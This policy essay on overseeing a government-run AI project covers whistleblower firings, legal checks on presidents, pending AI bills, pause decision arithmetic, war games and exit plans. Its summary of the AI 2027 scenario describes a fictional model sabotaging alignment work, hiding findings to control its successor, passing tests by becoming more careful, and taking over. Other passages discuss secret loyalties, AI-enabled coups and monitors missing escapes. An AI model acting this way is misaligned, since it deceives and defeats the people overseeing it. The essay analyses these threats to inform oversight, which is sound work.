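The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking a story about new model designs to the press and said they had never knowingly gone beyond their jobs. Korbak had tried to follow the policies as they stood, but the investigation had no precedent and the rules for it "were being developed in real time". Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email in an executive's account and told the executive within minutes. She had already asked the company to remove her access to the account. Balesni believes that OpenAI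 fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

The accounts differ most on whether the rules were clear, and a written policy dated before the chats would largely settle that. OpenAI had good reason to worry about spies, and disappearing messages leave auditors nothing to examine. But two of the researchers needed to talk to outsiders to do their jobs, and a company that changes the limits during an investigation should expect some people to misjudge them. The researchers also warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak openly. That is plausible, but the researchers are not neutral witnesses, and outsiders can't easily measure how much employees are holding back.

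This conflict would be worse in a national project, because a researcher who discussed a classified model with METR might be committing a crime. The project could give named outside reviewers security clearance from the start and tell staff in writing what they may share with those reviewers. Korbak and colleagues want something similar at OpenAI, where Altman had promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as employees. The project could also require an independent panel to approve the dismissal of anyone who had recently raised a safety concern. If people who object lose their jobs or their access more often than their colleagues, the dissent channel has become a way to identify them.

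### Limits on automated research

If AI systems did the project's research, they would strain all of these safeguards, because people would still review the work at human speed. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that if research ran 30 times as fast, people might need to spend 30 times as many hours reviewing it. At that speed, a quarterly report would cover seven and a half years of ordinary progress. "Pacing the Frontier", a July letter that thezvi reproduced, says that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

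Other AI systems could do part of the reviewing. If they approved nine-tenths of the work and sent the rest to people, human review would still take three times the original hours, and the project would rely on AI to catch most of AI's mistakes.

Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants the board to approve a plan for automated research before that research begins. The plan would set a hard limit on how much AI may speed up the project, specify which decisions AI may never make, and list the safety research that AI should do. Hastings-Woodhouse does not give a figure for the limit, but the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical threshold is a possible reference point.

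Managers would probably resist this limit more than any other rule, because the project needs a faster pace to stay ahead. They could comply on paper by choosing a baseline that made the speed-up look small, or by having people approve every change but giving them less and less time for each. Auditors could test the quality of review by planting errors in the work and counting how many the reviewers catch. If the reviewers caught nine in ten in January and only five in ten in June, the project would be moving faster than they could check its work.

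### Whether the rules would stop the project altogether

Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for a system much more capable than today's. A project that followed the design strictly would have to pause at some checkpoint and wait for scientific breakthroughs, which might take years. This strengthens the objection that a strict burden of proof amounts to a ban, which a government trying to beat a rival would never accept. Hastings-Woodhouse replies that the project should accept the delay and prepare for it.

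The objection is weaker for the early steps, such as testing a model in isolation, which need less evidence of safety. The board could also approve a model for safety research before any other purpose. The project would then keep learning, and some of the findings might help with the next safety case.

It is much stronger for systems that would do research with little supervision, which a government in a race would want most. Barnett and Scher still consider it an open research question how a project could build such AI safely or notice in time that its approach was too dangerous. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause before circumstances required a pause, and a national project could easily do the same. Its leaders should therefore decide before the project begins whether they would accept a delay of several years. If they would not, the government should say how much risk it is prepared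 to take instead.

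## Making the rules bind the government that owns the project

Leaders who agree at the outset to a delay of several years may change their minds when it arrives. A government that writes its own safety rules can also suspend them, and it will most want to when the rival is gaining, which is when the rules matter most. Economists call this time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott illustrated it in 1977 with houses on a flood plain. A government says it will not build flood defences there, to discourage people from moving in. People move in anyway because they expect the government to protect them once they are there, and it does.

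The leaders of a national AI project might start by scoring a catastrophe as a loss of 100 and coming second as a loss of 10. Suppose staff later estimate that a new system has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The expected loss from using it is then 20, while the expected loss from pausing is at most 10, even if the rival is so close that a pause would certainly lose the race. By their own scores the leaders should pause. But if they are frightened, they may decide that coming second is really a loss of 30, and go ahead.

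A rule that nobody could suspend would also be dangerous, because the leaders might learn something that justified a different decision. Suspending the rule should therefore be slow and visible, and should require the agreement of someone who does not run the project.

### Who can undo each safeguard

| Safeguard | Who can undo it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | In a day, possibly in secret |
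| Statute | Congress and the president together, or a large majority in Congress alone | Usually years, but days in an emergency |
| Condition on funding | Congress, by dropping it from the next budget | Within a year |
| Independent regulator | The president, by dismissing its members, or Congress, by changing its powers | In a day for a dismissal, even if a court later finds it illegal |
| Special inspector general | The president, after giving Congress notice | In a month, or a day if the president ignores the notice period |
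| Notification of congressional leaders | The president, by telling them late or telling them little | At once, and they may not find out |
| Courts | A higher court, or Congress by changing the law | Months or years, but a first ruling can take as long |
| Allied governments with a formal say | Either side, by withdrawing | Months under most treaties, at once under an informal promise |

Executive orders are the easiest rules to adopt and to drop. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. President Biden's 2023 order made companies tell the government about their largest training runs and share their safety tests. Hastings-Woodhouse calls it the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier AI, and Trump revoked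 it on his first day back in office. A president may not have to announce such a change. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed Justice Department legal opinions under which a president can depart from an executive order without changing its published text.

Congress moves much more slowly. By mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That slowness would also protect a safety law from repeal, except in a panic. Congress authorised military force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A president can also break a law in secret, as George W. Bush arguably did that autumn when he ordered surveillance without the warrants that a 1978 statute required. But a statute gives officials grounds to refuse. In March 2004, Justice Department leaders threatened to resign over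 the legality of that surveillance, and Bush changed the programme.

Congress could also withhold part of the project's annual funding until the project's board accepted a safety case. But after Congress banned spending on the Contra rebels in Nicaragua in 1984, White House staff funded them with profits from secret arms sales to Iran. A national AI project might be able to earn its own money, so a funding condition would work only if Congress also controlled that income.

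Regulators and inspectors general can check the government only while they keep their jobs. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the legally required 30 days' notice. A judge ruled that September that the dismissals were illegal but did not reinstate anyone, because Trump could have given notice and dismissed them again. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the model for Hastings-Woodhouse's board. Even if the courts eventually side with a dismissed official, the decision the official would have blocked may already be a year old.

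Allied governments are harder for a president to dismiss, but the one good precedent is discouraging. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill promised that neither country would use the atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain consented in July 1945 without taking much part in the decision. Roosevelt had kept the agreement from Congress. Some senators were appalled when they learned of it in 1947, and the United States got Britain to give up its veto in January 1948. Allies would have more leverage over an AI project if they could withhold something it needed, such as the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips.

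No single measure on the list would stop a determined president, but several together could make suspending a rule slow and public. Before the project starts, Congress could pass a law that lets the president suspend a safety rule only in writing and for 30 days, with copies to the board and to congressional leaders. Only Congress could extend the suspension. It might well do so, but people outside the project would have had a month to examine the evidence. The law would need careful definitions. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives presidents 60 days to obtain approval for hostilities, and in 2011 the Obama administration kept bombing Libya past that limit by arguing that the campaign did not amount to "hostilities".

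### The Atomic Energy Commission

A government might want to let the project's own managers regulate it, since they understand it best. The United States tried this with nuclear power. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the bomb programme, and in 1954 told it both to encourage private nuclear power and to license it.

The two jobs soon conflicted. In June 1956 the Commission's panel of reactor experts reported that it did not know enough to say whether Fermi 1, an experimental reactor, would be safe at its planned site near Detroit. The Commission kept the report from the public and issued a construction permit in August. One commissioner, Thomas Murray, told Congress about the report, and the next year Congress required the Commission to publish the panel's advice on every licence. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant in Fermi 1 and some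 of the fuel melted, though little radiation escaped.

In 1961 the Commission created a separate regulatory staff, but it still answered to the same commissioners as the people promoting reactors. A decade later, small-scale experiments suggested that the emergency cooling systems in ordinary reactors might not work. At public hearings in 1972, some of the Commission's experts testified that they shared these doubts, and it emerged that managers had discouraged them from saying so. Congress broke up the Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, and an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy took over research and weapons production.

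The break-up left out the reactors and factories that the government used to make weapons. The Department of Energy continued both to run them and to judge their safety. In June 1989 federal agents raided one of its plants, Rocky Flats in Colorado, over suspected environmental crimes, and the contractor later pleaded guilty and paid $18.5 million. Congress had set up an outside safety board for the weapons plants only the year before, and the board could only advise. Anyone designing oversight for a national AI project should expect the same pattern, with an independent regulator for private companies and a national security exemption for the government's own work.

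Separating the regulator from the builder did not guarantee good regulation either, as the Davis-Besse case showed. Supporters of nuclear power have the opposite complaint, that a regulator with no responsibility for building reactors has too little reason to approve them. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to license reactors without unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear technology. An AI regulator would face the same complaint when it refused a request. The complaint could be fair, but the Atomic Energy Commission's record suggests that putting the builder in charge of regulation is a poor remedy.

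### What secrecy takes away

Secrecy helps protect a lead from theft, but it also shuts out most of the people who could notice a broken rule. Outside researchers can't test a secret model, reporters can't describe it, and most legislators vote for its budget without knowing what it funds. In June 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war production, asked about a huge construction site at Hanford, Washington, where the Manhattan Project would make its plutonium. Secretary of War Stimson told him the site was secret, and Truman dropped the inquiry.

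A government can instead give security clearances to a few overseers, who can then read test results, question staff in private and recommend withholding money. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for revealing a secret in a speech on the floor. Their colleagues could still remove them from the committee that gave them access.

In July 2003 the White House briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, on President Bush's secret surveillance programme. That day Rockefeller wrote by hand to Vice-President Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff, so he could not properly evaluate the programme. He kept a sealed copy of the letter as proof of his concern. The public learned of the surveillance from The New York Times in December 2005. An AI briefing would be at least as technical,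 and a senator told that a model had passed its alignment tests would not know to ask whether the model had recognised them as tests.

Overseers with security clearances, legal authority and expert staff can still depend on what the agency they oversee tells them. From 2006 a secret court supervised the National Security Agency's collection of Americans' phone records. In January 2009 the court learned that fewer than 2,000 of the nearly 18,000 phone numbers on a daily alert list met the standard it had set. The agency had misdescribed the list to the judges for more than two years, apparently because nobody at the agency fully understood how the system worked.

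An AI project could make its overseers less dependent on what it tells them by letting them bring cleared technical staff, run their own tests and read the logs directly instead of summaries. It could also keep its models and methods secret while publishing its safety rules and the date of each suspension of a rule. Rivals would learn something from a published suspension, chiefly that the project was under pressure, but the public would at least know that the government had suspended a rule it had promised to follow.

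### The bills in Congress

Three serious federal bills on frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, and none had become law. All were responses to private companies. In September, a coalition letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) urged the Senate to have "the government, not AI companies" set binding standards. Representative Sara Jacobs said in a statement published by her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." The same reasoning would apply to a government that built AI itself, but the bills do not cover that case.

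According to Hashim and colleagues, all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in how much they would control before a model's release.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. It covers entities "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, defined as those that have spent at least $1 billion on AI and taken in more than $50 million in revenue over three years. A publicly funded government laboratory might have no revenue and so not qualify as large. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes "lawful activity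 of the Federal Government". A company working for the government could still count as a developer, but its lawyers would probably argue that the exclusion covered its government work.

Two other features of the July text would weaken it even for companies. The regulator could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it, even if better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less computing power. The bill also treats a risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it, so anyone who valued beating China highly enough could justify a large risk. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. The July version would have overridden some new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to FAI, a think tank, but the revised one would leave stronger state laws in place.

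Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had called for independent monitors inside AI companies and for a law that applied to all of them. Like any review before release, the approval requirement would not reach a national project that kept its best model secret, even if the law covered the project.

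The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to what a national project would need. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. But most of these measures would start only after 18 months. If AI time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold in that time. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once.

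Even if Congress extended these bills to government projects, their penalties would have little effect. A fine would move money from one part of the federal budget to another. The president can fire the Commerce Secretary, who could hardly halt a project the president wanted to continue. State laws would not bind the project, because states cannot regulate the federal government unless Congress clearly allows it.

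Congress has made its rules bind the federal government before. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could not fine the Department of Energy for past pollution at its Fernald uranium plant, because Congress had not clearly given up the government's immunity. Within six months Congress changed the hazardous waste law so that states could fine federal agencies. It could make AI rules bind the government too, by naming federal agencies and their contractors as developers and giving enforcement to a body outside the president's cabinet.

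Any exemptions from the rules would have to be written carefully. The waste law lets a president exempt a federal site for a year at a time if doing so is in the country's "paramount interest". In the 1990s workers at the secret air base known as Area 51 sued over the burning of toxic waste. President Clinton exempted the base from disclosing classified information about its waste, and the courts dismissed the workers' main case because hearing it would have exposed state secrets. Clinton and his successor renewed the exemption every year.

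### A project that can ignore its overseers

A project that escapes oversight is dangerous even if its AI does exactly what its leaders want, because those leaders could use it to take power. In their Forethought note, Hadshar and Davidson give this as their main reason for opposing a single Western project. Merging the AI companies would remove the competitors best able to detect wrongdoing and most eager to expose it. The project would also have no commercial reason to share its best systems, so everyone else would fall further behind it. With fewer independent experts watching, someone inside could more easily train an AI with a secret loyalty to one person or group.

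Davidson, Hadshar and their colleague Lukas Finnveden developed the argument in a 2025 paper on coups. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to obey them, and enough refusals can defeat a coup. If AI could do the work of both, a small group would need far less cooperation. The project's leaders might not plan to seize power at first, but they could use an emergency with a rival to justify keeping powers they had taken temporarily.

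Hadshar and Davidson suggest letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them, and legally barring the project from investing in the media or lobbying politicians. But they concede that these protections are easier to reverse than real competition, because companies compete to survive, whereas a government can change its policy. They have seen no design that seems nearly strong enough, and ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks.

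How much this should worry a government depends on how far ahead the project gets. Anyone can now download models about four months behind the best public ones, so a project with only a four-month lead could not easily overpower a country full of people using them. A project that automated its research and kept the results secret might gain a far larger lead. Companies could also seize power with a large enough lead, and voters cannot remove a chief executive. But an elected government already controls the police and the army, and if it also had the most capable AI, fewer institutions could resist it.

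Hastings-Woodhouse lists an internal power grab among the emergencies the project should plan for, and assigns the planning to a division that tracks rivals. That division would struggle to act if its own superiors were the ones seizing power. It would be better to give Congress and an outside regulator their own computers and technical staff, so they could examine each model for secret loyalties before the project used it. They would need the computers and staff from the start, because they would have the most leverage while the project still depended on them for money and legal authority.

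### Whether oversight would cost the lead

Supporters of a race can reply that heavy oversight would use up the lead that gives a project time to be cautious. If a project needed 12 approvals a year and each review stopped work for a week, it would lose 12 weeks, almost all of a three-month lead. With two-day reviews, it would lose about three and a half weeks.

Some of the delay is avoidable. Reviewers who work on site can start before staff ask for approval, and the project can continue other work during the review. Oversight by several bodies would take longer if each demanded its own tests, so they should share test results but decide separately.

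Overseers could also leak secrets, but they would be few compared with the staff. If each person with access had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking something serious in a year, a project with 5,000 staff could expect five leaks a year. Fifty overseers would add one more leak every 20 years. Foreign spies might target overseers especially, and some politicians talk too freely, so the government would have to protect overseers as carefully as it protects the staff.

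Oversight would still cause some delay, and with a three-month lead that might decide the race. But Aschenbrenner's argument for having a lead is that the project will use part of it for safety, and a review that finds a dangerous fault is one such use. The delay is therefore a reason to make oversight faster. A government could start on this before launch by timing a full review of an existing model. If the review took six weeks, the government should hire more reviewers before it considered dropping any rules.

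## Choosing whether to continue, slow down, stop or change course

When a review finds a dangerous fault, the project leaders' choice of response depends mainly on whether alignment still looks manageable and whether the rival is close. They will not be sure of either answer, but each combination points to a different response.

| | The rival is far behind | The rival is close |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment looks manageable** | Continue, and use the spare time for more testing | Continue, with short delays for checks |
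| **Alignment looks hard** | Spend much of the lead on safety before continuing | Stop the most dangerous work, fall back on a safer system and seek an agreement |

### When at least one answer is good

If alignment looks manageable and the rival is far behind, the project can continue without hurrying. The main danger is overconfidence in good test results. The project has time to test more, and staff could also rehearse a halt. Leaders could open talks with the rival while neither side is desperate. Marsh argues in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* that the United States should start planning a narrow deal as soon as possible, because the longer it waits, the more chips there will be to track down.

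If alignment looks manageable but the rival is close, a long delay would give up the lead for little extra safety. But a competent rival would probably find alignment manageable too, so its victory would be unlikely to end in loss of control. The main reason to prevent that victory would then be the power the rival might gain. Leaders may think that reason is good enough, but they should not present it as a safety argument.

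Aschenbrenner's plan to use the project's lead for safety work, which Marsh calls "burn the lead", fits the case in which alignment looks hard and the rival is far behind. Marsh would have AI do much of the alignment research. The project should decide beforehand how much of its lead to use. With a nine-month lead, it might set aside six months for safety work and keep three in case it has overestimated the lead. If the rival gains ground during the pause, the project will be in the worst of the four situations.

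### When alignment looks hard and the rival is close

A project that began in late 2026 would probably have a lead of under a year, so it could easily face bad news about both alignment and a rival's progress, which would make every option dangerous.

The best argument for continuing is that a less careful rival would otherwise build the system. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, imagines American officials who fear they are losing control of events, while analysts insist that China would carry on if the United States slowed down alone. The argument only requires the project's system to be safer than the rival's, which could be true even of a flawed project if the rival knows less about alignment and punishes staff who object.

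The argument assumes that finishing first stops the rival from finishing at all. Suppose the project's system carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe and the rival's 40 per cent. If the project wins but the rival then completes its own system anyway, and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.70 × 0.60 = 58 per cent.

That is worse than the 40 per cent from letting the rival build alone. An aligned system might help defend against a misaligned one, which would lower the figure. Otherwise, after winning, the project would need some way to stop the rival, by force or by agreement. The rival's leaders can make the same argument about the project, and each side then sees the other's haste as confirmation of its fears.

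A short pause that uses up part of the lead makes most sense when staff have found a specific fault and have an idea how to fix it. OpenAI resumed training within weeks of stopping in September 2026. A pause is much less promising if nobody understands why the model misbehaves, because after three months staff may have only a better description of the problem.

The project could also halt alone, with no date for resuming. This would mean one fewer dangerous system, and it would be a strong warning to other governments because the leading project would be giving up something it badly wanted. A rival that learns by copying the leader would probably slow down too. But if the rival can continue without the leader's work, an indefinite halt leaves the outcome to people who may have seen none of the evidence of the danger.

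Another option is to accept a less capable system that people can understand and control. The project could bar AI from designing its successors, or require models to reason in plain language that monitors can read. It might then keep the more dangerous system switched off and use the weaker one for alignment research or to defend the project's computers. A rival could still pull ahead with a more capable system, and a model good enough to do alignment research may itself be hard to control.

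An international halt is the only option that would remove the pressure to race from both sides. If the rival agreed and each side could check the other's compliance, a halt would also allow years of safety work instead of months. Barnett and Scher favour this option, although they think a halt might have to last decades. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published Marsh's essay, prefers a long slowdown. According to *Executive summary*, a reader's account of the group's reasoning, treaties do not last for ever, so it is better to build superintelligence under good conditions than in a chaotic race after a treaty collapses. That reasoning depends on solving alignment before the treaty ends.

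Marsh also considers sabotaging the rival, but rejects the idea because sabotage would gain much less time than a deal and could lead to a world war. Preparing for a race can make a deal more or less likely, because a longer American lead gives China more reason to negotiate but also makes racing more attractive to Washington.

Leaders can combine options. They could stop the most dangerous work immediately, set a fixed date for reviewing the halt, keep a weaker model in use and approach the rival for talks. If the rival refuses and keeps gaining, they can reconsider the halt, which they could not do after losing control of a system.

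### When a pause is worth the risk

A rough calculation shows what this choice depends on. Suppose that continuing carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe. A pause would cut the risk to 10 per cent, unless the rival overtakes the project in the meantime and builds a system that carries a 40 per cent risk. If q is the chance of being overtaken, the risk with a pause is

0.10 × (1 − q) + 0.40 × q = 0.10 + 0.30q.

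This is less than 0.30 as long as q is below two thirds, so leaders who cared only about avoiding a catastrophe should pause even if they thought the rival slightly more likely than not to overtake them.

Most leaders would also fear losing to a rival whose system worked. If they count that as half as bad as a catastrophe, the expected loss from being overtaken is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.70. The expected loss from a pause becomes 0.10 + 0.60q, and pausing is better only if q is below one third.

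The limits move a good deal when the inputs change:

| Change to the example | Highest acceptable chance of being overtaken, if only a catastrophe counts | The same, if a safe rival victory counts as half a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 67% | 33% |
| The pause cuts the risk only to 20% | 50% | 20% |
| The rival's system carries a 60% risk | 40% | 29% |
| The rival's system carries a 30% risk | 100% | 36% |
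| Continuing carries a 50% risk | 100% | 67% |

Analysts have the best chance of estimating q, because they can compare the two sides' models and the project controls how long it pauses. They know much less about how far a pause would reduce the risk, since nobody knows how fast alignment research would advance. The danger of the rival's system is at least as uncertain, especially if the rival works in secret. Research cannot settle whether a safe rival victory is half as bad as a catastrophe, because that is a value judgement. In the original example, that judgement halves the acceptable chance of being overtaken, so elected leaders should make it openly.

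The risks also tend to move together. If tests show that alignment is harder than expected, the rival's system is probably more dangerous too, and a pause may achieve less. Suppose all three risks rise by 20 percentage points, to 50 per cent for continuing, 30 after a pause and 60 for the rival. The highest chance of losing to the rival at which a pause is still worthwhile stays at two thirds if only a catastrophe counts, and rises from 33 to 40 per cent if a safe rival victory counts as half as bad as a catastrophe. Bad news about alignment is therefore not a reason to race, even when it applies to both sides.

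The example favours continuing too much in one respect, because it assumes the project is certain to win if it does not pause. If the rival had a 20 per cent chance of winning anyway, the one-third limit would rise to about 47 per cent. Leaders should ask how much a pause would add to the rival's chances, as the increase may be smaller than they fear.

### The committee in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, a committee has to make this choice within weeks. The committee's decision concerns OpenBrain, a fictional American company with a Chinese rival called DeepCent. By September 2027 OpenBrain has a model, Agent-4, that is better at AI research than any person. Agent-4's 300,000 copies make about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, and the staff rely on an older model, Agent-3, to help check the copies'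 work.

Agent-3 discovers that Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when someone adds random noise to it. Noise should make a model worse, so this suggests that Agent-4 has been sabotaging the work. Tools that read its internal states also detect thoughts about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated tasks. Any one of these findings might have an innocent explanation. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and use Agent-3 to design a more transparent system, but DeepCent is only two months behind.

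After a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to The New York Times, the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up America's lead. OpenBrain's chief executive proposes more safety training and monitoring, so work can continue at almost full speed. The story then splits into two endings.

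In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Staff make some quick fixes and the warning signs disappear, but only because the model has become more careful. It designs a successor loyal to Agent-4. China's leader, alarmed by the misalignment evidence, offers unprecedented concessions for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" Misaligned AI later takes control of both countries' systems and kills almost everyone in 2030.

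In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Staff cut off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate, and bring in several dozen outside researchers. They question isolated copies of the model, which contradict one another, and work out that Agent-4 has been hiding its discoveries so that it can control its successor. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down only after they establish this.

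In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, which has to reason in English. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but people can read its plans, and studying it helps them build an aligned successor. OpenBrain loses its lead because of the slowdown. It recovers because the president uses the Defense Production Act to transfer other companies' computers to it, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. When its models reach superintelligence, the alignment team again has too little time to be sure they are safe, but the models turn out to be safe.

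In AI 2027, whether humanity survives depends on how two committee members vote on slowing down. Both endings are invented, so they are not evidence that a real pause would work. The scenario is more useful for its account of when evidence of misalignment appears. The committee has only circumstantial evidence when it votes, and investigators find convincing evidence because the project slows down. A real project that demanded proof before pausing might never get it.

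The characters also treat a two-month gap as though DeepCent could close it in two months. In August, AI speeds up research 10-fold at DeepCent and 25-fold at OpenBrain. Two months at OpenBrain's speed would be 50 months of ordinary progress, which would take DeepCent five months at 10-fold speed. DeepCent would probably need less time than that, because its research would speed up as its models improved, but the committee may still have had more time than it thought.

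Lifland, a co-author, said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the group had tried to write an ending in which the world survived even if alignment took more than a few months, but couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. In the slowdown ending they published, people lack the time to be confident and are partly lucky. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) revisits another convenient assumption, that OpenBrain could simply shut down Agent-4. In this variant, OpenBrain also has two American competitors only a month behind.

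The AI Futures Project's list of updates indicates that the group has since moved its forecast dates both earlier and later. Kokotajlo's median date had already moved later by the time the group published its forecast, according to AXRP. In July 2026 the group went from forecasting to recommending a plan. *AI 2040* describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of". Much of the economic change from AI would still happen. In the new scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

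### How players choose in war games

War games let people make these choices under pressure without an author deciding the result. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies racing to develop more powerful AI. Its organisers published lessons from 43 games played over four years. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players who had strong incentives to compete. Players did best when they recognised the danger early, built trust over years and made agreements that each side could check. Races were destabilising even before anyone had built the most powerful systems. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that an invasion of Taiwan had become more likely.

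RAND has tested a situation closer to that of a national project. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise in which players advise the president. They first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has crossed what it regards as the AGI threshold and asks for government support.

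Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American work or hindering China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China. How aggressive they were also depended on whether they thought the first country with AGI would gain a lasting advantage. They all had the same briefing, so they disagreed largely because of beliefs that the briefing could not settle. Before a crisis, a real government could ask its advisers what they believe on these points and what evidence would change their minds.

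The leading country's choices may matter most. In one session of an AI Futures Project exercise, a cautious and competent American government led an international pause, and people kept control easily. In another, only the Chinese government was cautious and competent. It had much less power to make the others stop, and the AIs won easily. These were only two sessions, but they suggest that a project with a lead should not wait for its rival to propose a halt.

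None of these games can show how likely an outcome is. The designers decide how fast AI improves and how often a treaty fails, and players who know the game is about dangerous AI may be looking for the danger. The lessons of Intelligence Rising also come from people who helped to run it and may more readily remember the games that fitted their views. Girven reports that RAND has run its scenarios 52 times, using more than 1,400 hours of players' time, and says that the purpose is preparedness rather than prediction. Each run lasts two hours, and the players do not have to defend a pause to voters or work for months on a project they might have to stop.

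War games are useful for exposing gaps in a plan. If players cannot agree on who may order a halt, or nobody knows whom to call in Beijing, a real project can fix that before a crisis. The project would learn most by using its own managers and officials as players and running the same crisis several times with different evidence about alignment.

### How to leave a national project

If a project concludes that its strategy is too dangerous, it needs an alternative. Barnett and Scher rate four scenarios by how much of each major risk they involve. In the first, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work (an "off switch") and later use it. The others are a US national project, light regulation of private companies, and a standoff in which countries keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage one another.

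| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and international halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

On these ratings, moving from a national project to a standoff would reduce the risks of loss of control and bad government, but the risk of war would stay high. A standoff would also require each country to be able to see and disrupt the other's progress, which would be difficult if both had hidden their work behind strong security.

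The comparison makes the halt that Barnett and Scher favour look better than it should, because the first row assumes that countries have agreed to stop and do so. They themselves list difficulty of implementation as one of the halt's drawbacks. A president would be choosing between a project and an attempt at a halt, which might fail. To compare them fairly, analysts would have to estimate the attempt's chance of success and describe where failure would leave each country.

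Before a project could change course, it would have to recognise that its strategy was too dangerous and find a way to reduce racing between countries. Barnett and Scher list both problems as open research questions, so a government should not assume that its project will know when to stop.

Before it starts, a government could name some of the results that would make it stop racing, such as a fix that fails on two successive models or a monitor that misses an escape attempt staged as a test. It should also decide what will happen to the staff, chips and model weights afterwards. If researchers expect to lose their jobs when the project stops, they have a reason to keep it going. A halted project would still need them to study its models and advise on an agreement.

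### Plans for five crises

Hastings-Woodhouse wants the division that tracks rivals to prepare for five crises: an American pause, a threat of war, a Chinese breakthrough, the theft of model weights and an attempted coup inside the project. The plans should be as detailed as the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the US government's general plan for nuclear war from 1961 to 2003.

The plan for an American pause would apply if the project had stopped training because of an imminent catastrophic risk, the board found the concern credible, and there seemed to be no safe way to resume for some time. The United States would tell China that it had stopped, ideally provide evidence that China could verify, and begin work on a non-proliferation treaty. A close rival might respond by trying to win the race. But it might learn of the pause through its spies anyway, and evidence of a shared danger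 would give it a reason to stop too.

That evidence would have to convince a suspicious government without showing it how to build the system. In *AI 2027*, American diplomats warn China that its AI is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine the weights. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse. A real project could reduce this problem by having scientists from both countries agree in advance on tests that each side would take seriously.

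In the second crisis, a nuclear-armed rival threatens to attack because it thinks the project is about to gain a decisive advantage. The president would need to know in advance what the project could offer to calm the rival, such as a temporary halt or a visit to a data centre, and how quickly.

Hastings-Woodhouse points out that nobody can take back stolen weights, so the response to a theft would have to include diplomacy with whoever holds them. If the project already knew the model was misaligned, it might have to warn the thief and explain how to contain the model. Officials would find that very hard to approve right after a theft.

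An internal coup might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention, and someone outside the project should have the authority to order either.

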